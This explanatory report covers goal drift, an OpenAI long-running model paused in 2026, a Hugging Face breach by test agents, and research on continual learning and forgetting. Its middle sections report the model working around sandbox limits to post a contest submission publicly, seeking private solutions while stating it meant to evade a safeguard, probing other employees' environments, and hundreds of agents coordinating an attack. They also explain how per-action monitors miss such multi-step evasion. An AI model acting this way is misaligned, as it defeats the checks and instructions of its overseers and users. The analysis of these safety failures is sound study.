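A model that resists drift can still accept correction. GPT-5.1 ignored the pressure from investors, recovered from another agent's drift and still changed course when the experimenters rewrote its instructions. Qwen3-235B kept its old goal after the same change, even though it was one of the models most prone to inheriting drift. A developer who wants both properties in an agent therefore has to test for both. So far, the evidence that one model can have both comes from short simulations with assigned goals.

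## The long-running OpenAI model that was paused in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that kept working at its task past limits where earlier models had stopped. This is nearly the opposite of the fault that goal drift experiments look for, in which agents give up their task too easily. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access to the model, changed the model and its safeguards, and let staff use it again.

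### The Erdős proof

OpenAI designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. It first became known for a result in geometry. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. The best known arrangement, a rescaled square grid, gives

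$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, its proof constructs arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. At that value, raising the guaranteed number of pairs per point tenfold takes about $10^{71}$ times as many points. But $\delta$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, whereas the conjecture required it to shrink toward zero. Erdős's arrangement can be understood through the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a+bi$ with whole numbers $a$ and $b$. The model replaced them with number systems that have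 richer symmetries and so produce more unit distances.

This was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics or given a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. People still did important parts of the work. OpenAI's staff chose the Erdős problems they tested it on, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the paper has no human co-authors, though one person ran the model and two others verified the result.

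One wrong step can invalidate a long proof, so the result is good evidence that the model can keep an extended argument consistent. It is weaker evidence about how the model would handle months of ordinary work, because the goal never changed, the model didn't have to predict anyone's behaviour, and experts could check the answer at the end. OpenAI also does not say how long the proof took.

### Persistence past earlier limits

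While monitoring limited internal use of the model, OpenAI staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. When earlier models met a restriction in their sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which an agent works, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by acting outside the sandbox.

One case arose in a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement to the training method. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions call for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour getting past the sandbox restriction that was supposed to prevent this. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

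OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The damage was small, and the contest arguably benefited, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

The model made a common kind of mistake about which instructions to follow, and the mistake had consequences outside the company because the model was persistent. An earlier model could have made the same mistake but would have stopped at the sandbox, so nothing would have leaked.

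A rough calculation shows how much repeated attempts matter. Suppose each attempt to pass a restriction has a small chance $q$ of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.001$, a model that stops after one attempt almost never gets through. One that makes 100 attempts gets through about 10% of the time, and one that makes 1,000 about 63%. A model that learns from each failure would get through more often.

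A developer writing a safety case may conclude that a restriction is strong because it held against several generations of models, when those models had merely stopped testing it. That record is weak evidence that the restriction will hold against a more persistent model, even one no more skilled at any single step.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. The company gives no date for the pause, but it had begun restoring access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July.

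### Judging actions and judging trajectories

Many safety controls for AI agents examine one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. These controls work badly when a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Office spending rules have the same weakness. If an employee may approve payments of up to $1,000, ten $1,000 payments to one supplier can each follow the rule even though together they make a $10,000 purchase that needed a manager's approval. To notice this, someone has to look at all ten payments together and ask what they are for.

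In a similar case that OpenAI describes, the model was working on a problem and found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to obtain them. When a safeguard blocked the first attempt, the model continued through steps that the safeguard did not recognise as a violation. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the safeguard.

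The case was easy to understand afterwards because the model had written down its purpose. Someone reading the whole trajectory would have found it, while a control that checked only the latest action would have missed it. If models stop writing out such intentions, the pattern of their actions will be the only evidence.

OpenAI responded with a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to review what the model and the monitor did during long sessions.

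Judging trajectories also has drawbacks. The first few payments in the office example look innocent even to an attentive reviewer, so a monitor may recognise the pattern only after much of the harm is done. A monitor that pauses too readily interrupts useful work, and long runs give it more chances to do so. If it raised a false alarm on one action in a thousand, it would stop a run of 5,000 actions five times on average. OpenAI made its first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Users can also misjudge alarms, since they may have days of activity to review and usually want the task finished.

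### Tests as long as the real runs

OpenAI's other main lesson is that tests before release should resemble the work the model will really do, including how long it takes. The company observes that long-running models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks, and that tests designed for shorter runs can miss what happens later.

Suppose a model does something unwanted once per 100 hours of work on average, at a constant rate as in Ord's model of failures. A one-hour test would reveal the behaviour about 1% of the time, and a run lasting a 168-hour week would reveal it about 81% of the time. Short tests are adequate in this simple case, because 168 separate one-hour tests also have about an 81% chance of revealing it.

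No number of short tests will find a problem that emerges only later in a run. A model may look for a way around a restriction only after the permitted methods have failed, or break a rule only after context compaction has removed it. In the speedrun case, a half-hour test would have shown the model staying inside its sandbox.

OpenAI built new adversarial tests from the failures it had observed, and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. That is encouraging, because a model can improve on a test without improving elsewhere. But tests built from past incidents may miss failures that staff didn't notice. Testing a month-long run also takes about a month, even if a developer runs many tests at once, and a substantial change to the model may require another test.

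For these reasons OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests is enough, and that developers should begin with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The argument is sound, but this approach depends on the first serious failure being small enough to survive and visible enough to catch. The speedrun submission met both conditions, although the pause came too late to undo what the model had done.

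### Forgotten instructions and deliberate workarounds

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. When it trained them to remember better, the model stayed aligned for longer. This agrees with the experiments on goal drift and compaction, in which agents often kept the task but lost the restrictions on it. It also suggests that better memory may be enough to prevent some misbehaviour, in cases where a model breaks a rule because it has forgotten it.

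Poor memory cannot explain everything OpenAI saw. The model that tried to get the private solutions described its own efforts to get around the safeguard. Better recall would help there only if the model also gave the restriction more weight than the task. OpenAI took other steps to make the model less likely to act without permission in pursuit of a user's goal, but it does not explain what they were or how much each contributed. It also gives no figures for the memory training, so the size of the resulting improvement is unknown.

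In both of OpenAI's detailed examples, the model was doing something people had asked it to do, and its misalignment lay in the means it used. The case is therefore poor evidence that a model has formed long-term aims of its own. Anthropic's risk reports address more directly whether training on long tasks produces such aims. Even without them, an agent that treats every restriction as an obstacle to its assignment can do serious damage during an ordinary job.

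### Restored access and the replay test

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

This is thin evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI does not give the number of replays or the share of actions caught. It acknowledges that the model would not necessarily repeat its earlier actions, because the model's behaviour varies and the reconstructed situations were imperfect. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards after studying failures like these, so new situations would have been a harder test.

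The severity ratings also warrant some caution. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model tried and failed to enter other employees' computing environments for no good reason. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end in its own environment, but the command timed out and had no effect. "Low severity" may fairly describe the results, but an attempt that fails by luck is still a warning that a later one could succeed.

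OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the weeks after it began restoring access. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of sessions, which the company does not disclose. If no serious circumvention occurs in $N$ independent sessions, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about $3/N$. After 300 such sessions, the rate could still be 1%, which would be high for a tool that a whole research organisation uses every day. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented alignment tests and close monitoring as regular parts of internal deployment.

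### Long runs and cooperation in the Hugging Face incident

Another OpenAI incident in July also provides evidence about run length. Agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats the breach as separate from the pause, and according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards OpenAI had built for its long-running model were switched off during the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many agents ran for days. One passed its notes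 to another with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A project can therefore outlast any single run, and limiting each agent's budget does not necessarily limit the group. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the message board. Difficulty also mattered, since 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. The main model's training had also encouraged persistence and cooperation, so the incident cannot show what long runs alone would have caused. The investigators had only six days on site, did not examine the training and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records.

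### How far to trust OpenAI's account

The account of the paused model comes from OpenAI, which chose the examples, rated their severity and decided when the model was safe enough to use again. It includes details that reflect badly on the company, such as the public leak and the actions its new monitor missed, so there is little reason to doubt that the events took place. The claim that the changes fixed the problem is harder to assess. It would help to know how many sessions OpenAI ran, what share went wrong before and after the changes, and how that share rose with the length of the run.

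The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR urged AI companies to log such behaviour systematically and to open the most serious cases to independent investigation. METR had already documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly went against what their developers or users intended. If companies also recorded the length of each run, outsiders could begin to measure whether the risk per hour rises as agents work longer.

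## Learning through notes and memory with the weights unchanged

An agent with frozen weights can carry experience from one task to the next if developers save the experience as text and have the scaffold show that text to the model again. Researchers disagree about whether this can ever give a model what an employee gains from months in a job.

### How agents carry experience forward

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form new lasting memories. Such a person relies on diaries and notebooks. Agents have several equivalents:

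| Method | What persists | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full history of earlier work, up to the size of the window | At every step |
| Written notes | A summary of past sessions or a profile of the user | At the start of each session |
| Searchable memory | Documents and records in a database | When a search returns them |
| Saved skills | Folders of instructions and resources for recurring jobs | When the agent opens the folder |
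| Edited instructions | A file of standing instructions, such as the AGENTS.md file that coding agents load | At the start of each session |

With every method, the model has to read the saved material in its context window before using it. This lets a person inspect a note and correct or delete it, and lets a newer model read the notes an older one left.

The main limit is the size of the context window. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. An agent that took in 25,000 new tokens an hour would fill a million-token window in 40 hours, so a job that lasts months requires some way to choose what to keep. Some developers train the model itself to do this. With a technique called Context-Folding, the agent works through a subtask separately and then replaces the steps with a short summary, which cuts the text in its active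 window to about a tenth.

### The path of a single lesson

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. The database lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that doesn't know this might report the price of $50 headphones as $5,000 and then find out that its answer was wrong.

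The agent has to work out why it failed, and it can easily draw the wrong conclusion. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk on the benchmark, describes an agent that was forecasting sales. After the first feedback, the agent concluded that its forecast was too high and lowered it. After the next, it concluded that it had lowered the forecast too far and returned to the original number instead of choosing one in between.

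If the agent does identify the problem, it has to write the lesson down at the right level of generality. "Electronics prices are in cents" will help with later questions. "Prices are in cents" will make the agent's answers for books and toys a hundred times too small, while "the headphones cost $50" will help only if someone asks about the same headphones again.

The note then has to be in the context window when it is needed. Mem0, one of the memory systems in the benchmark, retrieved the ten stored memories it ranked as most relevant to each step. A question about the cheapest camera may not resemble a note about units of currency, and if the note ranks eleventh, it isn't added to the context.

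Even a model that sees the right note may not use it. Asawa describes an agent with a notepad dismissing relevant information because it seemed to belong to a different medical study.

If an agent succeeds at each of these four steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, only about 41% of its lessons will help it. With a long context, the agent can skip two of the steps, writing a note and searching for it.

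A useful lesson can also become false. Halfway through the 40 questions, the database moves to a new format, with renamed tables and reformatted columns. The agent has to notice which of its lessons no longer hold and discard only those. Asawa and colleagues found that the systems often stuck to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

### What Dots and ChatGPT retain

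OpenAI launched Dots, a line of personal agents, on 29 September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan on 2 December, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. The agents run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that a Dot works towards its assigned goals around the clock and carries context between channels, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it on Slack. When it has no task, it does background research using the connected apps, during which it can read but cannot send messages or change anything. According to OpenAI's announcement, as summarised in Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots*, Dots also learn a user's preferences and adapt to feedback over time.

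An agent can do all of this with stored text. Training separate weights for each user would be expensive, because companies keep costs down by serving many users at once from the same weights. ChatGPT's memory is one example of a text store, although Dots may use a different design.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts that users asked it to remember. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Dreaming, which writes memories from past conversations and updates them automatically. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the memory can also draw on a user's instructions, files and connected apps, but does not keep every detail. Users can review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that they cannot see the full memory. This weakens one advantage of storing what a system learns as text rather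 than in weights, which is that a person can check it.

In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The system still missed about one fact in six and more than a quarter of preferences. These scores measure what ChatGPT remembers, so they don't show whether it does later tasks any better.

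### The dispute over on-the-job learning

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on Patel's podcast several months later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

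The best argument for Patel's view is that notes preserve only what someone can put into words. A good editor or salesperson improves through thousands of small corrections, most of which they could never write down, and much of an employee's value comes from this gradual improvement. Transformer compares today's models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that a model learning from its context probably recombines ideas it already has, whereas changing the weights might let it form new ones.

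According to Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, a system would need more than good memory to learn as people do. It would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the new material without losing the old.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, by contrast, expects that further scaling of existing systems will produce learning that is "indistinguishable from how humans do it". An agent with a very large context window, good search and broad training might not need to learn the way a brain does, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A model that already knows most of what a new employee would have to be taught also has less to learn on the job.

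Some researchers conjecture that ordinary training and learning from context both approximate Bayesian learning, in which a learner revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. A reader of the sceptical post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* uses this to ask why learning from context should be the weaker of the two. If the conjecture holds for both, they may differ only in degree, such as in how good the approximation is or how much evidence fits in the context window.

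Some of the disagreement is about how much continual learning matters rather than whether models can do it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually, which is compatible with Patel's claim that they lack this ability. The main disagreement is over how much of a worker's improvement over several months can be captured in text that a model can use, and experiments can begin to measure that.

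### Measuring the gain from experience

A high score does not show that an agent has learned anything, because a strong model may do well on every task from the start. Rising scores are not conclusive either, since the later tasks may be easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on the same tasks. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts fresh each time. If $r_t$ is the score on task $t$, the gain is

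$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with experience}} - r_t^{\text{without}}.$$

To compare different kinds of work, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with experience}} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, if an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

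The benchmark has six kinds of task: querying the database, working in an unfamiliar codebase, forecasting sales, forecasting disease outbreaks, finding free radio channels and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits. Each contains patterns that the agent can discover only through experience. These are some of the results:

| Memory method | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
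|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts its history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, a searchable memory | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
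| Notepad the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE and for the notepad with GPT-5.4, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history did with the same model. When the environment changed, Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most useful knowledge, an advantage the averages don't show, while systems that kept more of the history adapted faster.

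These results give both sides of the dispute some support. Agents improved with experience while their weights stayed fixed, and the simplest method was among the best, as Lambert's view would suggest. But the best system captured only a quarter of the possible gain, and hardly any system learned anything on the outbreak task. Even an ideal learner may be unable to reach the maximum score, so a quarter may be better than it sounds.

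The sequences contain only tens of tasks, and Asawa cautions that they may be too short to show the limits of keeping everything in context. The models date from the first half of 2026, so the results cannot show whether Douglas's prediction for that year came true.

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, tests newer models on 120 jobs from 89 professional roles. Each job has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one job, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, and later uses its findings to diagnose a bug, adapt a fix and write a notice for customers. The agents keep their notes and skills throughout the exam, and their weights do not change.

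The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% with feedback and a second attempt after a failure. The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points. An agent that forgot everything between jobs could also use feedback to correct its work, so this improvement is not a gain from experience in Asawa's sense. To isolate the effect of memory, the team would have to compare these results with runs that reset the agent's memory before each job, which it describes as a separate experiment.

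As a rough check, the pass rates show no visible improvement as the agents worked through a job. With feedback, the median system passed the first level in 62.5% of jobs and all five in 8.3%, close to the roughly 9.5% expected if its chance of passing had been 62.5% at every level. The agents may still have learned something, since later levels have more requirements and learning could have offset the added difficulty.

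### When changed weights beat added context

In July 2026 Harrington and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. They applied eight methods to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, changed only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Four other methods trained all the weights, and the last two compressed material into a small set of trained numbers. In three of the experiments, the model went through a series of stages with about 500 examples each.

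The stages in one experiment covered three unrelated subjects: software tool use, finance questions, and biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains a model on new material while keeping it close to its own earlier answers, was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

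This is the study's clearest case for changing the weights, but the design disadvantaged the text methods. Harrington and colleagues carried a single prompt or playbook from stage to stage, so lessons about biology could displace lessons about finance. An agent with saved skills could keep a separate file for each subject and open the right one. The scoring also gave zero to any answer in the wrong format, and each subject had its own format, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been formatting errors.

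Another experiment tested whether the model could learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing its knowledge of unchanged facts. At first, the model seemed to learn the most new facts with the text methods, but at the expense of old ones. Self-distillation seemed to do even more damage, lowering the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15.

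Many of the "changes", however, were only formatting edits. When the team removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the damage from self-distillation disappeared, but so did most of the learning. Only two methods, both of which change the weights, scored clearly above the untrained model, at about 0.22 against 0.17. The original test had 50 changed facts per stage, and if the cleaned version was no larger, that difference amounts to two or three facts. The study also did not include a searchable memory, the obvious way to give a model new facts.

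Updating the weights also had an advantage when the lesson was a faint pattern that was hard to put into words. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GEPA wrote generic advice about financial analysis, and its predictions for later years got worse. With self-distillation, accuracy on later years rose to about 62%. This looks like the kind of unspoken skill that Patel's side has in mind, but the evidence is weak. Each year had only 50 test reports, and if the 62% figure comes from 2020 alone, guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

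Learning through text worked well in the experiment closest to an agent's ordinary work, where an agent carried out chains of actions in a simulated Gmail account, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the weights of the smaller Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its rate from zero to 40%. These results don't show which method is better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from another agent's experience instead of its own. Both methods did badly on ten-step chains, where the trained model succeeded 6.7% of the time.

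A larger model could probably write better notes and use them better, so the results for Qwen3-8B may overstate the advantage of changing the weights. Asawa and colleagues tested much more capable models but no method that changes the weights. The two studies therefore don't establish which approach would teach a frontier agent more over several months.

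## Changing a model's weights after release: SEAL and later methods

An agent can use a lesson stored in its model's weights without having to find and reread a note. But training a network on new material can destroy abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is one of the main reasons companies freeze the weights of the models they release.

### How learning a second task erases the first

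Suppose a network has only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Task A requires $w_1 = 1$ and does not depend on $w_2$. After training on task A, both weights happen to equal 1. Task B requires the weights to add up to 4, so its error is $(w_1 + w_2 - 4)^2$. Training on task B alone raises both weights at the same rate, because they affect the error equally, and stops when both equal 2. The network now does task B perfectly and fails task A.

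The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$ would have solved both tasks, but nothing in task B's data favours that solution. Freezing the weights would have protected task A but made task B impossible to learn. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces this trade-off between stability and plasticity to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s. The problem is much harder in a language model, because a weight may contribute to thousands of abilities and nobody has a full list of them.

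### The classical remedy

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation, which appeared in a journal in 2017. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

$$E(w) = E_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2.$$

Here $E_B$ is the error on task B, $a_i$ is the value of weight $w_i$ after task A, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect the old task. The number $F_i$ estimates how quickly performance on task A worsens as $w_i$ changes. In the two-weight example, $F$ is positive for $w_1$ and zero for $w_2$, so the penalty holds $w_1$ at 1 and lets $w_2$ rise to 3. With $\lambda = 4$ and each $F_i = 1$, the penalty would protect both weights equally, leaving both at 1.5 and solving neither task.

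The method worked on small networks. A single network trained with the penalty learned to play several of ten Atari games, while an agent with ordinary training never learned more than one, and its total score stayed below 1 out of a possible 10.

This method fits language models less well because the developer has to recalculate the importance of the weights whenever the task changes, and material from ordinary use has no clear boundaries between tasks. The formula also treats each weight's importance as independent of the others. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks*, a 2021 review, called the method promising but considered its broader applicability unresolved.

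Replay, which mixes old training data with the new, is simpler and often effective. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the stored data must grow with the number of tasks. A language model's old data also includes much of the internet and the text used in several later rounds of training, so the developer has to choose what to replay.

### How SEAL works

Both remedies require training data that somebody has already prepared. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, June 2025) describes SEAL, a method from MIT in which the model prepares its own. The paper compares the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the rewritten notes are easier to learn from.

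Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of the passage's implications. From the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work", for example, it could write that construction began in 1924. The method then trains the model on these notes with LoRA, a cheap form of training that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

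$$W' = W + BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, so they contain few numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

An untrained model doesn't know which notes will make good training material, so SEAL teaches it through two nested loops:

1. The outer loop selects a passage and a set of questions about it.
2. The model, with weights $\theta$, reads the passage and writes several candidate self-edits.
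3. For each self-edit, the inner loop trains a copy of the model on those notes, which gives new weights $\theta'$.
4. The updated copy answers the questions without seeing the passage, and its accuracy determines the reward.
5. The outer loop trains the original model to write more notes like the successful ones, then returns to step 1.

The outer loop teaches the model to write useful notes, and the inner loop puts the content of a particular passage into its weights. After this training, the model can write notes on a new passage and update itself without the reward step.

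*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, including its scaffold. SEAL and the follow-up both restrict self-edits to training data and training settings.

### SEAL's results on facts and puzzles

The factual test used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. The model had to answer without the passage in its prompt.

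| Training material | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Training on the model's notes produced most of the gain, and reinforcement learning added 7.3 percentage points for one passage but only 2.8 for 200. Before reinforcement learning, Zweiger and colleagues also tried asking the model to rewrite a passage in several ways instead of listing implications. Training on these notes gave 49.4% accuracy, better than SEAL's main result. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 55.6%, so the two improvements add up, but a developer could get much of the benefit from a better prompt.

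In the other test, a model with one billion parameters solved visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. A self-edit was a choice of training settings, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and what learning rate to use. The model trained on 11 puzzles and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. SEAL succeeded in 72.5% of these 40 attempts, compared with 20% for self-edits without reinforcement learning and zero when the model only read the examples.

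The puzzle set was tiny, and the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the best human-designed settings, which scored 100%. The result shows that a model can learn to choose good settings when they exist, but it provides little evidence of how often such updates would help on puzzles in general.

### The cost of SEAL and its forgetting

Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and question a whole model to calculate one reward. Each round of the factual experiment required 750 such tests (50 passages, five self-edits per passage, three repetitions of each) and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Once the model has learned to write self-edits, a new passage needs only one update, so using the system would take much less computation.

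A more basic difficulty is that every training passage came with questions and correct answers, which an employee's working day does not provide. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage, but its questions might miss the same things as its notes.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* also reports a test in which the model received eight passages in sequence, made a new self-edit after each, and was retested on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on early passages fell gradually as the edits accumulated, but did not collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this forgetting. An agent that updated itself once every working day would reach eight edits in less than two weeks.

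### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

SEAL's inner loop uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate fixed examples. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Both could reach similar scores on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning weakened older abilities, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

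Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. They measured the change on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training. One of their experiments used pictures of digits and accepted any even number as the answer to a picture of an even digit. Suppose a network starts with the probabilities below, and the imitation examples happen to give "8" as the answer.

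| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 82.5% | 1% |
| 8 | 10% | 16.5% | 98% |
| 7 (wrong) | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Divergence from the original | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Both trained networks are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning made the correct answers the network already tended to give more likely, whereas imitation replaced its most likely correct answer with another.

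Across training methods, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. The researchers also built imitation examples that changed the digit network as little as possible. Training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the size of the change matters more than the type of training.

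This gives developers something to measure without listing every ability the model might lose. However, the mechanism is still unclear, and the language models had only three billion parameters. Theory is also at an early stage. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026) proposes a mathematical account for deep, wide networks because little theory explained when and why continual learning fails.

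### Self-distillation

Many jobs provide only examples of good work, with no score that reinforcement learning could use. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from examples while keeping the change small. One model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the task $x$. As the teacher, it also sees a worked example $c$. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The basic objective is to minimise

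$$D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

The student thus learns to act as though it had seen the example. Because the teacher is the same model, its answers stay close to what the student would have written. On a tool-use task, seeing the right example raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%. Even so, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by imitation.

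A seven-billion-parameter model then learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning one after another. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with imitation its earlier skills declined as soon as training moved on. In a separate test on natural disasters of 2025, self-distillation reached 89% accuracy and imitation reached 80%. On questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts, the scores were 98% and 80%.

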